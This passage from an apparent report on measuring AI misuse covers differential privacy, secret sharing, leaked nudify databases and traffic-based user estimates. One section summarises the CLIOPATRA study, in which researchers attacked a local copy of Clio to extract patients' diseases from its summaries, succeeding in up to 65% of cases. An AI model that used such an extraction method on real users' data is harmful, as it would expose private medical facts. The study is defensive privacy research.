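The standard deviation of 1.4 people applies to a count published once. If a provider publishes a count every month at ε = 1, the privacy losses add up to 12 over a year for someone who appears in all of them. To keep the year's total at 1, each month's ε must be 1/12, which raises the standard deviation to 17 people. A monthly count of 100 is still usable with that much noise, but a count of 10 isn't.

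The noise also grows if the provider counts conversations instead of users. The provider then has to cap how many conversations each person can contribute, because the noise must be large enough to hide the heaviest user. With a cap of 50, the standard deviation is 71 conversations, and a user with 5,000 abusive conversations is counted as having 50. Cheu and colleagues' system can set such caps automatically, with a target of about the 83rd percentile of users' contributions. That is reasonable for ordinary product statistics, but a few people can account for most abusive conversations, so the cap could remove much of what the provider wants to measure. It is safer to publish the number of users and treat the number of conversations as a separate, rougher estimate.

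None of this corrects for a classifier's mistakes, which can easily outnumber the true cases when misuse is rare.

### Urania and SHIP

Clio has no mathematical guarantee of this kind. Tamkin and colleagues explain that such guarantees are hard to apply to rich text descriptions, so Clio relies on several layers of protection that worked in tests. Researchers at Google have tried to add a guarantee while keeping the descriptions.

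Liu and colleagues' system, Urania, chooses its cluster centres with a differentially private algorithm and adds noise to each cluster's size. It skips clusters whose noisy size is too small. In the remaining clusters, a language model assigns each conversation up to five keywords from a prepared list, and Urania adds noise to the keyword counts. Another model writes each cluster's summary from the most frequent keywords alone. It receives no conversations, so it can't leak one even if it fails to follow its instructions. The total ε is the sum of the values for the three noisy steps. The summaries are less specific than Clio's, and they miss a rare kind of misuse if its cluster is too small or if no keyword describes it.

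*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) starts from the questions analysts want to answer. A model identifies the attributes needed to answer them, such as the topic of a conversation or the type of advice. SHIP then builds a tree of categories for each attribute, partly from the data and partly from a language model's general knowledge. Finally, it releases a table of invented records whose statistics approximately match those of the real records. Analysts can use the table to estimate how often two attributes occur together, such as a type of fraud and a language.

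Systems that discover categories in private data need a threshold, because the name of a category can give someone away if only one person ever discussed it. SHIP keeps a discovered category only if its noisy count exceeds

1 + σ × z

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and z is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability δ. If σ is 10 and δ is one in a million (both illustrative), z is 4.75 and the threshold is about 49. A category with 25 conversations would almost never get through, so the formal method has much the same blind spot as a minimum cluster of 50. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that discovery misses rare categories, which is why SHIP asks a language model to suggest the missing ones.

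An analyst who names the category in advance doesn't need this threshold. The name didn't come from the data, so publishing it reveals nothing, and the analyst can report a noisy count of 25 (or even 3) beside it. This is another advantage of fixed categories for rare misuse.

Using SHIP's released table to answer factual questions about WildChat conversations was, on average, 12.7 percentage points more accurate than using the best earlier method. But SHIP divides its privacy budget among many attributes and levels, so a regulator interested in one rare kind of misuse would probably do better to use the whole budget on a single count.

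### Adding up several companies' counts

One company's logs can't give an industry total, and companies may not want to reveal their figures to competitors. Secure multi-party computation lets them calculate the total while keeping each company's figure private. *N-Parties Private Structure and Parameter Learning for Sum-Product Networks* (2025) uses a version called secret sharing, in which each organisation splits its number into random-looking pieces and distributes them among the participants.

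In this illustration, companies A, B and C have found 120, 45 and 300 accounts running romance scams. Each company splits its count into three numbers whose sum, with the thousands dropped, equals that count. For A, 412 + 903 + 805 = 2,120, which becomes 120.

| | Piece for A | Piece for B | Piece for C | True count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From A | 412 | 903 | 805 | 120 |
| From B | 650 | 217 | 178 | 45 |
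| From C | 88 | 531 | 681 | 300 |
| Total, without thousands | 150 | 651 | 664 | 465 |

Each company adds up the pieces it received and announces only that total. The three totals add up to 1,465, and dropping the thousands leaves 465, the correct sum. Repeating the procedure with each company's number of users gives the denominator.

The total can still reveal a company's count. If only two companies take part, each can subtract its own count to learn the other's, and in a group of three, two could combine their counts to work out the third's. Adding noise to the total would protect individual users, but hiding a company's whole count would take far more noise.

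Secret sharing also doesn't verify the counts that companies enter. A company could enter zero instead of its true count, which would lower the total without the others knowing. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that federated learning, a related technique that lets hospitals train a shared model without exchanging patient records, doesn't ensure the integrity of the data they contribute either. An auditor would have to check each company's count before the company enters it. The companies would also need to agree on one case definition, and a scammer with accounts at all three would still be counted three times.

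### An attack on a copy of Clio

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested whether an outsider could extract private facts from Clio's published summaries. The researchers attacked a copy of Clio on their own computers, not Anthropic's system. The targets were 100 synthetic medical chats mixed with real chats from WildChat. The attacker knew a patient's age, gender and one symptom and tried to learn the disease.

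The attack recovered the disease in up to 65% of cases, and when it gave an answer, it was almost always right. The 65% came from a copy of Clio that ran on Qwen models with a sample of 1,000 chats. With Claude models, for which Anthropic wrote Clio's instructions, the figure was 17%. Larger samples gave more protection. Against Claude models, an attacker who knew five symptoms succeeded in 26% of cases when the sample had 1,000 chats and 2% when it had 100,000.

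Anthropic's pilot used even larger samples, so the risk to any one user was probably lower than 2%. But a privacy guarantee is supposed to cover every user, and 2% of users with a sensitive conversation could be many people.

According to Annamalai and colleagues, Anthropic responded promptly, commented on how feasible such an attack would be, and acknowledged the overall risk. It said it was exploring better filters for sensitive content and tighter limits on access to Clio. The researchers doubt these measures will be enough without a formal guarantee. They are also unconvinced by the Imperial College audit, in which testers failed to identify any user in two weeks. The researchers think the audit didn't cover attackers with inside knowledge of a study, such as one of the outside researchers or an acquaintance. In its published threat model, Anthropic considers interference of this general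 kind possible but far too difficult for the likely reward.

(Kairouz works at Google and is also an author of Urania, SHIP and Google's system for phones, so he has a professional interest in formal guarantees. That doesn't affect the measured success rates.)

For counting misuse, the safest response to the attack would be to publish only a few noisy counts in fixed categories, without written summaries. Readers would then often have no way to find out what the cases in a category have in common.

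### OpenAI's figures for rare events

OpenAI has already published rates for events about as rare as many kinds of misuse. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that, in a given week, 0.15% of active users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. MLex's *OpenAI estimates 0.15% of ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal intent* (2025) notes that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so these percentages correspond to at least 1.2 million and 560,000 people. Counting users in distress is a similar measurement problem to counting users who misuse the system.

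OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its definitions and methods improved, and that later figures might not be comparable. It also said that some users appear in more than one category, so adding the percentages would count those users more than once, and that its detector has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases. The announcement gives no margin of error and no error rates for the detector, so readers can't correct the figures themselves.

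OpenAI also reported that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The 0.15% of users counts only explicit signs, so the two figures differ in case definition as well as denominator.

Even so, a company that can publish a rate of 7 in 10,000 for psychosis or mania can also publish rates for attempted fraud or requests for fake nudes. It could use the same kind of detector and the same weekly denominator.

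### Who decides what gets published

OpenAI Signals reports on four subjects: adoption over time, differences between regions, use at work, and use outside work. Misuse isn't among them. Balayn, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework to Characterize Reporting on Generative AI Use*, found selective reporting of this kind across the industry when they reviewed 111 public documents from major AI developers. The documents discussed potential uses more often than actual ones and rarely said where or when people use the products. Many didn't explain their methods properly, or made general claims that their data couldn't support. (Several of the reviewers work at Microsoft, which sells AI products itself.)

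Anthropic similarly concedes that the analyses AI companies publish often address the companies' questions instead of researchers' questions. Its pilot partly addressed this problem. The agreements limited Anthropic's review to privacy, confidential information, accuracy and anything that could help people break its rules, and the researchers are allowed to publish findings that embarrass the company. But Anthropic chose partners it already knew and trusted, and its staff made the final decision about which data to share. None of the three groups chose to study misuse.

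Selective publication biases the evidence even if every published number is correct. Suppose ten companies each measure the same kind of misuse and only the five with the lowest rates publish. The average of the published rates will be too low, and correcting for detector error will not fix it. A regulator could prevent this by setting the case definition, the unit and the publication date before any company runs the count.

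## Leaked galleries, shared chats and press reports as samples

Some evidence of misuse becomes public without any AI company deciding to publish it. For example, a service may leave its stored images open to anyone on the internet, chatbot users may volunteer their conversations for research, or a journalist may hear from a victim. Such collections are case series, like Anthropic's study of 832 attackers, so they can't show how common misuse is in general.

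### Three exposed image stores

In March 2025 the security researcher Jeremiah Fowler reported finding an open database of files from GenNomis, a South Korean image generator that offered face swaps and "nudify" content. His report, *Thousands of AI & DeepFake Images Exposed on Nudify Service Data Breach* (2025), is in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of news reports about harm from AI. In November, journalists at 404 Media found open storage belonging to Secret Desires, an erotic chatbot and image generator. A Mashable article in the same catalogue, *'Spicy' AI chatbot and image generator left millions of photos exposed* (2025), summarises their findings. In December, Fowler's *Popular AI Generator Exposed Over One Million Images* (2025) described a third exposure, at the image generator MagicEdit.

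| | GenNomis | Secret Desires | MagicEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 93,485 images and text files | Nearly 2 million images and videos | 1,099,985 images and videos |
| When users made them | Unknown | Partly before the company dropped its face-swap tool in 2025 | Unknown |
| What the finder examined | A "limited sample" | Images, videos and file names | A "limited sample" |
| Result | Nearly all explicit | AI-made files mostly explicit | Nearly all pornographic |
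| After the finder made contact | Database closed, and deleted days later | Files inaccessible in about an hour | Database closed |

These accounts report how many images were explicit, but not what share were abusive. An explicit picture of an invented adult is not misuse under most rules. Fowler saw what looked like sexual images of children in both of his databases, but he didn't count them. In the MagicEdit report, he assumes that the real people in uploaded photographs had not consented, but later says he isn't claiming this. He doesn't say how many files he opened or how he picked them, so readers can't calculate a margin of error.

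The totals also include items other than abusive images. The GenNomis figure includes text files that recorded users' prompts. If every image had its own text file, there were about 46,700 images. Yet the machine-written summary in OECD's *Exposed AI Deepfake Database Raises Human Rights Concerns* (2025) refers to "over 90,000 AI-generated explicit images". The Secret Desires total mixes AI-made pictures with ordinary photographs of real people, including Snapchat screenshots and at least one yearbook photo.

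### How a file gets into the sample

A service has to leak before anyone can study its files. Mainstream services leak as well as sexual ones. TechRadar's *Top Android AI photo and video editor* describes an editing app that exposed nearly two million users' images and videos. The researchers who found them blamed developers who skip basic security to release products quickly. A company that neglects security may well neglect moderation too, in which case leaks come disproportionately from services with a lot of abuse.

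A leak contains only what the service kept. The GenNomis database had a folder called Face Swap, probably the best place to look for images of real people, but it disappeared before Fowler notified the company. MagicEdit's privacy policy said that it didn't save users' faces to the cloud, so an outsider who trusted it would not have expected a leak to contain any.

The users are also unusual, because they chose a service that advertised sexual content. People who wanted a birthday card went elsewhere.

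Finally, the finder looks at only some of the files. Opening a few files from each folder doesn't give a random sample, and stopping at the first illegal picture gives one even further from random. What a visitor sees can also depend on how they reached the site. IWF's *'Disturbing' AI-generated child sexual abuse images found on hidden chatbot website* describes a site that a member of the public had reported. Analysts at first found mostly cartoon-style pictures, none of which they could act on. When they later followed a social media link to the same site, they found photorealistic images of child sexual abuse.

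In this hypothetical example, all AI image services together make 1 billion images in a month, and the service whose images leak specialises in sexual images.

| | Images | Abusive images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked service | 1 million | 400,000 | 40% |
| All other services | 999 million | 99,900 | 0.01% |
| Total | 1 billion | 499,900 | 0.05% |

The share in the leak is 800 times the overall share of 0.05%. If 99 of the other services were just like the leaked one, the overall share would be 4%, but the leaked files would look the same. A hundred similar services is plausible, since *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026), by ISD, a think tank that studies online harm, identified 181 nudify websites. A regulator can't tell from the leak alone whether the overall share is 0.05% or 4%.

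### Volunteered conversations

Chat collections go through the same kind of selection, even when everyone involved behaves well. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) offered free access to ChatGPT to anyone who agreed to have their transcripts collected. It gathered a million conversations, and a later version includes conversations up to July 2025. Researchers can use software to check every message rather than glancing at a few files.

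Two automatic classifiers looked for toxic text. At least one of them flagged 10.46% of users' messages, and both flagged 3.73%. (Toxic text is not the same as misuse, since it includes insults and sexual fiction.) Zhao and colleagues then ran one of the classifiers on other collections as well:

| Collection | How conversations got in | Messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | Users posted ChatGPT conversations on a sharing website | 0.16% |
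| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Visitors tried out models on a demonstration site | 3.08% |
| WildChat | Users chatted free and anonymously | 6.05% |

The highest rate is 38 times the lowest, even though both come from the same classifier. The samples probably differ because of who took part and what they chose to share. Few people would post their own abusive conversation on a public website, whereas a free, anonymous chatbot attracts people who don't want to use an account in their own name. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this bias.

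*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared WildChat's users with random samples of Microsoft's Bing Copilot users. WildChat's users resembled Copilot's most active ones, perhaps because they had come through Hugging Face, a site popular with AI developers. Among the least active users, creative writing made up 21.6% of conversations in WildChat and 3.5% in Copilot. That difference alone could distort a misuse rate. If a hypothetical 5% of creative-writing conversations and 0.5% of all others broke some rule, the rate among these users would be 1.5% in WildChat and 0.7% in Copilot, even though the rate for each kind of conversation was the same in both.

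*AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) calls WildChat probably the best public dataset of its kind. Outsiders can check results from it, which they can't do with the statistics AI companies publish about their own users.

### What a case series can support

One verified case can prove that a type of misuse happens. 404 Media's *A Massive Breach Reveals the Truth Behind 'Secret Desires AI'* describes people turning ordinary women's yearbook photos into AI pornography, so celebrities are not the only targets.

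A leak can also show the mix of abuse within one service, such as how many targets are private individuals, if someone draws a proper sample of the files. The mix may be quite different on another service, particularly one with different tools.

Leaks are especially useful for learning how cases are spread across users, which outsiders can rarely see. In April 2026, someone posted an AI girlfriend app's database on a dark-web forum. According to Malwarebytes' *NSFW app leak exposes 70,000 prompts linked to individual users* (2026), the database covered 106,362 registered users and 113,000 explicit prompts, with user IDs for nearly 70,000 of the prompts. Even if each of these 70,000 came from a different person, at least 36,000 users, or about a third, had no prompts linked to them. Someone with lawful access could pick out the prompts that meet a case definition and count how many users wrote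 one, ten or a thousand.

Without user IDs, one person's repeated conversations can look like a trend. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (2025) found 728 WildChat conversations about fish dying from farts, which it concluded probably all came from the same user. Hicke and Tomlinson could identify users only by scrambled internet addresses. They removed 3,099 addresses that looked like shared networks or were unusually busy. Based on their figures, these made up less than 0.2% of the addresses but accounted for about 21% of the conversations.

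A leak can also supply a multiplier to apply to another source, such as an estimate of how many people visit similar sites. BetaNews' *AI girlfriend apps leaked millions of intimate conversations and images* reports that two companion apps exposed more than 600,000 images and videos and data from more than 400,000 users, or about 1.5 files per user. The true ratio may be higher because the files were on a server that relays data in real time, and such servers often keep data only briefly.

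### Press reports and incident databases

Health agencies count diagnoses, but they also scan news stories and rumours for unusual events, such as a cluster of unexplained deaths in one town. This is called event-based surveillance. It is meant to catch new problems early, and incident databases do the same for AI.

*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu et al., 2024), an early study of this kind, collected 191 cases from media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024. The researchers used a tool that monitors social media, blogs and news sites, then searched for more articles by keyword. Two of them read each report independently. In about nine cases out of ten, people used a model's ordinary abilities, for instance to clone a voice, rather than attacking the model itself.

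The most common goal was to influence public opinion (27%), followed by profit (21%), fraud (18%) and harassment (6%). Marchal and colleagues present these as shares of cases, but the percentages in their table are out of 249 combinations of a tactic and a goal, so a case that involved three tactics can count three times. Research demonstrations make up 15% of the combinations, and many people wouldn't call those misuse.

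Newsworthiness probably affects the ranking even more. Suppose people make 100 fake clips of politicians and 100,000 fake nudes of private individuals, and journalists report 40 of the clips and 20 of the nudes. Two thirds of the press reports are about politicians, who account for 0.1% of the cases. Marchal and colleagues concede that the media favour sensational incidents, and that covert misuse, such as disguising malicious code, may go unreported. CSAM appears about ten times in their fifteen months of data. NCMEC received 4,700 reports with some link to generative AI in 2023 alone, though the two sources count very different things.

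Journalists also choose which details of a story to report. When a general chatbot app exposed about 300 million messages from 25 million users in early 2026, 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* opened with questions about suicide and making methamphetamine. That was reasonable for a news story, but it doesn't show how common such messages were. Coverage also declines as a type of case becomes familiar. A fake-nude scandal at a school makes national news the first time, but even the local paper may not cover the fiftieth, so press reports can become rarer while cases become more common.

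The OECD's incident monitor now uses AI for work that Marchal and colleagues did by hand. A model writes each entry's summary and the reason for classifying the event as an incident, and the monitor labels both as AI-generated. This is much faster, but the GenNomis entry shows how a mistake can get in. The number of entries is also a poor measure of misuse, because the monitor has a single entry for roughly 3 million Grok images, while another entry might concern one phone call.

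The AI Incident Database likewise groups similar events under the first one reported. An automated classifier labelled its entry *Secret Desires AI Platform Reportedly Exposed Nearly Two Million Sensitive Images* an unintentional privacy failure. That label describes the leak fairly but omits what users had done with the women's photographs, so a researcher who filtered the database for "malicious actors & misuse" would miss the entry. Searching the full text and then applying one's own case definition is safer.

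### Counting without looking

Possessing CSAM is a crime in many countries, and researchers can't assume that good intentions are a defence. Downloading a leaked gallery to sample it properly could therefore be an offence. Fowler says he never downloads or screenshots images that may be illegal, and according to SAN's *Unsecure database exposes 1 million pornographic AI images, deepfakes*, he also reported the MagicEdit database to NCMEC. His caution is one reason his reports contain so few numbers.

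The victims didn't agree to the images or to having strangers study them. Leaks can harm users too, and Malwarebytes expects blackmail attempts against the girlfriend app's users, many of whom may have done nothing wrong. WildChat's users, by contrast, gave consent and can have their conversations removed. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) releases only ID numbers that point to the official dataset, so those removals still take effect. But a user's consent doesn't cover the ex-girlfriend or colleague whom the conversation is about.

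Researchers can often avoid viewing images. Prompts stored in a file's metadata may show what the user wanted, and in the hidden-chatbot case IWF analysts judged that the prompts left no doubt about intent. However, a prompt doesn't show what the model produced, and a one-click nudify tool may not need one. Researchers can also use hash matching without viewing the images, but it misses most newly generated ones.

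For new images, the best option is probably to let a hotline with legal authority do the counting. The researcher would supply a case definition and a sampling plan. The hotline's analysts would check 1,000 randomly chosen files and return only the totals. If 40% of the files were abusive, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points.

If a finder waits for the count before alerting the company, the victims stay exposed for longer. But once the company knows, the files can be gone within an hour, so the police would have to get the company to preserve a copy first.

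## From web traffic to numbers of users

Leaks show what some people did on one nudify site. A regulator may also want to know how many people use such sites in total, but nobody keeps a register of users. Health departments face the same problem with people who inject drugs, and many departments use the multiplier method. Xu, Jing and colleagues (2022), in *Summarizing methods for estimating population size for key populations*, found that 26 of 120 studies used it, more than used any other method.

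### The multiplier method

Suppose that 500 people who inject drugs attended a clinic last year, and that a survey of people who inject drugs in the same city finds that 10% of them attended. If 500 people are a tenth of the group, the group numbers about 5,000:

group size = people the service counted / share of the group who used the service

*Population Size Estimation of People Who Inject Drugs* (Tordoff, Palayew and colleagues) explains that the people in the survey have to be typical of the group, though the clinic's patients don't. If interviewers recruit near the clinic and 20% of their sample has attended it, the estimate falls to 2,500.

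Both sources must also cover the same place, period and definition. If 200 of the 500 patients live outside the city and the survey covers only residents, the correct estimate is 300 / 0.10, or 3,000 people. The clinic must count people rather than appointments, because 500 appointments could be 100 people who came five times each.

Chance also adds error. If the survey has 400 participants and 40 of them attended, the true share could plausibly be from 7.1% to 12.9%, so the group could number from 3,900 to 7,100.

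Real estimates can vary much more than that. *A Bayesian approach to synthesize estimates of the size of hidden populations* (Wesson, Mirzazadeh and McFarland, 2018) lists six multiplier estimates of the number of people who injected drugs in San Francisco in 2009. The one based on clients of a group home was 5,200, or 0.7% of the city's adults. Tests for sexually transmitted infections at a city clinic gave 7,000, but HIV tests at the same clinic gave 81,500, or 10.5% of adults, with a range from about 700 to 162,000. Probably very few people in the survey had taken an HIV test there, and dividing by a tiny share magnifies any error in that share.

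Wesson and colleagues combined the six estimates with a starting value from national surveys. When they started from the 2.6% of US adults who had ever injected drugs, the result for San Francisco was 2.1%. Starting instead from the 0.3% who had injected in the past year nearly halved the result, to 1.1%.

Sabin, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Availability and Quality of Size Estimations of Female Sex Workers*, recommend using several methods, but point out that the combined estimate will still be wrong if the true number lies outside the range of the individual estimates.

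The "service" in the formula can also be a website. As a hypothetical example, if a nudify site had 60,000 users in March, and 12% of all nudify users said in a survey that they had used it that month, there would be about 500,000 nudify users in total. But site operators don't publish user counts, and a representative survey of people who make fake nudes would be very hard to run, so researchers have mostly used web traffic instead. Unlike a clinic's records, which include too few people and have to be scaled up, traffic figures have to be scaled down because they also count visitors such as journalists and people who leave after a few seconds.

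### How firms estimate traffic

Companies such as Similarweb estimate traffic to most websites without access to the sites' own records. They record the browsing of a panel of internet users and feed this and other data into a statistical model. Suppose a panel of one million people represents a billion internet users. If 200 panel members visit a site in March, the firm estimates 200,000 visitors, with a margin of error of about 14% from chance alone. If only five members visit, the margin is nearly 90%. Similarweb says its estimates are better for bigger sites.

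Panels have biases as well. Someone visiting a nudify site may well open a private browsing window, which some tracking software can't record.

Jansen, Jung and Salminen (2022) compared Similarweb's figures for 86 websites with those from Google Analytics, which counts visits through code on the site. Similarweb's figures were 19.4% lower for visits and 38.7% lower for unique visitors. However, *Google Analytics vs SimilarWeb* (Lupec, 2017) reports that Similarweb overestimated visits to 1,787 online shops by about 94%. Even two tools that measure visits directly can differ by up to 30% on the same site, according to Similarweb.

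QCRI's *Comparison of Google Analytics and SimilarWeb for Web Analytics* suggests a way to correct Similarweb's estimates. The error was fairly constant across the sites in the study, so anyone who knows one site's true traffic can adjust the estimates for similar sites. If police seized a nudify operator's records and found 1.3 million visitors in a month for which Similarweb had estimated one million, researchers could raise the estimates for the other sites by 30%. Many operators probably have such records, since ISD found Google Tag Manager, which site owners often use to run analytics, on 93 of the 181 nudify sites it studied.

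Visits, visitors and users are different units. Someone who opens a site three times on a phone and once on a laptop makes four visits and usually counts as two unique visitors, because analytics software counts devices or browsers rather than people. If the same person also tries another site, adding the two sites' visitor totals counts them at least three times. They count as a user here only after uploading a photograph.

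### Why the published totals don't show a trend

*A Revealing Picture* (Lakatos, 2023), a report by the social network analysis company Graphika, reported that 34 providers of fake nudes had more than 24 million unique visitors in September 2023. Bloomberg's *‘Nudify’ apps that use AI to undress women in photos are soaring* (Murphy, 2023) described these visitors as "24 million people", although anyone who visited three of the sites could be counted three times.

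Lakatos later led an investigation for Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception. The investigation, published in July 2025, estimated that 85 sites together drew an average of 18.5 million visitors a month and earned up to $36 million a year. Indicator (2025) then published an update on ten leading sites. An earlier ISD study, described in 404 Media's *New Research Shows Deepfake Harassment Tools Spread on Social Media*, counted visits to 31 sites, and ISD's newest figures run to March 2026.

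| Source | Period | Sites | Unit | Monthly figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakatos, for Graphika | September 2023 | 34 providers | Unique visitors | Over 24 million |
| Lakatos, for Indicator | Published July 2025 | 85 | Visitors | 18.5 million |
| ISD, in 404 Media | Published 2025 | 31 | Visits | 21 million |
| Indicator | October 2025 | 10 leading sites | Visits | Over 10 million |
| ISD | December 2025 to March 2026 | 181 | Unique visitors | 40.1 million |
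| ISD | December 2025 to February 2026 | Top 10 of the 181 | Visits | About 54 million |

The apparent fall of 23%, from 24 million to 18.5 million, could be due to a single large site that Graphika included and Indicator left out, or one that moved to an address Indicator missed. A few big sites dominate these totals, and ISD's most visited site alone had over 9 million unique visitors a month, more than the whole difference of 5.5 million. Indicator's list is longer, which makes a real fall seem more likely, but the 2023 figure covers a single month, which may have been unusually busy.

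The rise to 40.1 million is no more reliable as a trend. ISD's list includes face-swap tools, video generators and clothes-changing tools that can make sexual images but also have ordinary uses. The two lists of ten sites show how much this matters. ISD's ten had about five times as many visits a month as Indicator's ten had shortly before, and it is unlikely that use grew fivefold in so short a time. (ISD's period also includes January 2026, when the Grok scandal put fake nudes in the news.)

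Indicator's own comparison is the best evidence of a trend, because it follows the same ten sites. Visits to those sites rose by 4% in six months. This figure could still mislead if Indicator chose the sites because they were popular in October, since that would leave out sites whose traffic had collapsed.

Traffic to the main domain of one of the ten sites more than doubled, to 1.98 million visits. Visits to the other nine must have fallen by about 7%, by a rough calculation from the published figures. The site may have won customers from its competitors, or its own customers may have returned to the main domain from copies of the site on other domains.

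### From visitors to people who upload a photograph

This illustration starts from Indicator's 18.5 million visitors. The other inputs are assumptions.

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly visitors, added up across sites | | 18.5 million |
| Divide by the number of sites each person visits | 1.5 | 12.3 million |
| Multiply by the share of traffic that is human | 80% | 9.9 million |
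| Multiply by the share who upload a photograph | 5% to 30% | 0.5 to 3 million |

Most of the uncertainty comes from the share of visitors who upload. Raising it from 5% to 30% multiplies the estimate by six. Varying the number of sites per person between 1.2 and 2 changes the estimate by a factor of only 1.7, and varying the human share between 60% and 95% changes it by a factor of 1.6. Correcting for the undercount of visitors that Jansen and colleagues found would also multiply it by 1.6. A researcher with a limited budget should therefore prioritize studying what visitors do over buying better traffic data.

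The same assumptions applied to ISD's 40.1 million visitors give 1.1 to 6.4 million people. ISD's list of sites is wider, so more of the uploads will be harmless, such as a shop's picture of a dress. Even on a site that sells only fake nudes, some people upload pictures of themselves, so the number of uploaders isn't quite the number of people who committed misuse.

Payment data offer a rough check. Revenue of $36 million a year is $3 million a month. ISD found that monthly subscriptions typically cost between $10 and $20, so $3 million would come from 150,000 to 300,000 paying customers. Most sites offer between one and five free images, so many people upload without paying. If 10% of uploaders pay, there are 1.5 to 3 million uploaders, and if 30% pay, there are 0.5 to 1 million. These results fit the range in the table but support it only weakly, because the $36 million is an upper limit,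 the paying share is a guess, and the check isn't independent if the revenue estimate relied on traffic data.

Better payment data would be hard to get. ISD saw the names of ordinary card processors on dozens of sites, but when it traced payments on 28 of them, it found that some card payments went through cryptocurrency intermediaries. Operators' own claims are no substitute. One site claims to have paid $2.6 million in referral commissions of up to 40% of revenue, which would imply at least $6.5 million in sales. ISD quotes this claim, as does Patane in *(Don’t) Look at This Photograph*, a 2026 Graphika report, but Patane could not verify it.

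A survey of customers could ask how many of their visits ended in an upload and how many sites they used that month. People who made fake nudes of acquaintances would probably be less willing to answer than people who had only browsed, so the survey would underestimate the share who upload.

An exposed database with account numbers and dates would be the most useful source. Suppose it shows that 150,000 accounts uploaded photographs in March, and Similarweb estimated one million visitors to the site that month. The ratio is 15%. This ratio already accounts for bots and for Similarweb's error on that site, because its denominator is Similarweb's figure, so the 80% step is no longer needed. Applying the ratio to all 85 sites gives 18.5 million × 0.15 / 1.5, or about 1.9 million people. If databases from several sites gave ratios between 10% and 20%, the range would be 1.2 to 2.5 million, much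 narrower than before. The ratio would still be too high if people often opened several accounts to get more free images.

### Mirrors, hidden locations and bots

Many services run copies of their site at several addresses, called mirror domains. Patane found 20 Facebook pages advertising ten domains with slightly different spellings, all of which led to identical-looking websites. ISD linked many of the 28 sites it examined closely to operators with more than one domain. Leaving out a mirror makes the total too low, while including both a redirect page and the site it leads to counts the same visitor twice. It is better to group domains by operator before adding up traffic. This also helps after a court or hosting company shuts down one address, because traffic to that domain drops to zero but its customers may be using a replacement the next day.

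Virtual private networks (VPNs) make a visitor seem to be in another country. This can badly distort a national total, though it hardly affects a world total. ISD attributes 3.1 million of the 161 million visits to its top ten sites to the United Kingdom, and warns that VPNs make this figure unreliable. If a third of British visits came through foreign VPN servers, the true number would be about 4.7 million. Since July 2025, British law has required age checks on pornographic sites, which gives people another reason to use a VPN. A fall in apparent British traffic after a new law could therefore come from visitors hiding their location.

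Bots affect traffic figures less when the data come from people's browsers than when they come from requests to a server, which can include search engines' crawlers and security scanners. The assumed 80% share of human traffic may be too low for Similarweb data, but raising it to 100% would increase the final estimate by only a quarter. Companies that deliver web pages could provide a more direct count. Cloudflare, for example, serves 104 of ISD's 181 sites.

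### Apps, chat bots and the site list

Web traffic leaves out people who make the images in an app or a messaging service. In 2023, Graphika found 52 Telegram groups for making these images, with at least 1 million users in total. By March 2026, ISD had found at least 36 Telegram bots that make them. Some customers use both a website and a bot, so adding the totals for websites and bots would count those customers twice.

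Download figures for apps are large but hard to use. ISD cites an investigation by the Tech Transparency Project, a US watchdog group, which found that apps able to undress women in pictures had been downloaded 705 million times. That total covers all downloads since each app's release, not a month's use. It includes people who installed an app for another purpose, and it can count one person several times if they downloaded several apps. If 1% of the downloads led to a fake nude, there would have been about 7 million cases, but nobody has measured the actual percentage.

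The choice of sites can affect the estimate more than any of these corrections. ISD's researchers built their list from search engines, social media posts and links between sites, so they could have missed services that spread only through private chats. Similarweb had no data for 21 of the 181 sites. Those sites are probably small, and at 5,000 visitors a month each, they would add only 0.3% to the total. Including or leaving out one popular image editor could change the total by millions. Anyone repeating the estimate should therefore publish the rule for including a site and recalculate earlier months with the same list. They can share the list with other researchers in confidence, because publishing it would advertise the sites.

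### Searches and advertisements

Searches for nudify tools are easy to track, but only 25% of visits to ISD's top ten sites came from unpaid search results. More than half were direct visits, for instance from people who typed the address or had saved it. Search counts therefore miss many regular customers, and they also include searches by worried parents, victims and reporters. Posts from news outlets in ISD's monitoring data rose from 3,307 in December 2025 to 18,510 in January 2026, and such coverage can lead curious people to search without any change in use. Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu from searches, had a similar problem. Searches may also rise when a site closes, because its customers look for another one.

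Ads are a poorer guide to the number of users. Indicator found more than 25,000 nudify ads on Meta's platforms during 2025, but display ads supplied only 2.7% of visits to ISD's top ten. Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* explains that the ads mostly promote smaller services, while the most popular often get customers through adult websites and seem to have many repeat customers. Patane found that advertisers had replaced explicit terms with vaguer ones to avoid moderators, so a count based on the old keywords would fall even if the number of ads stayed the same.

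Posts on social media have the same weakness. Patane describes about 45,000 accounts on X, very probably automated, that posted more than 74,000 times to promote one service. The most active accounts got almost no response. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found that 1,021 of the 1,543 Reddit users who mentioned a nudify app had also shared a referral link, which typically earns the sender money or free images. Mentions of one app dwindled after a change in terms of service in October 2025, but a drop like that may mean only that promoters had less reason to post.

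Ads and promotional posts are more useful for finding new services. A small site may advertise heavily before a traffic panel can detect it, so a researcher who checks ads every month can add it to the site list in time to measure its growth from the start.

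## Asking people: surveys of victims, users and their acquaintances

Surveys can find cases that no company or hotline saw, as long as the victim has found out and is willing to say so. For example, web traffic data don't cover people who make fake nudes with a model on their own computer, but the person in the picture can tell a researcher about it, whichever tool the maker used.

### Three surveys of young people

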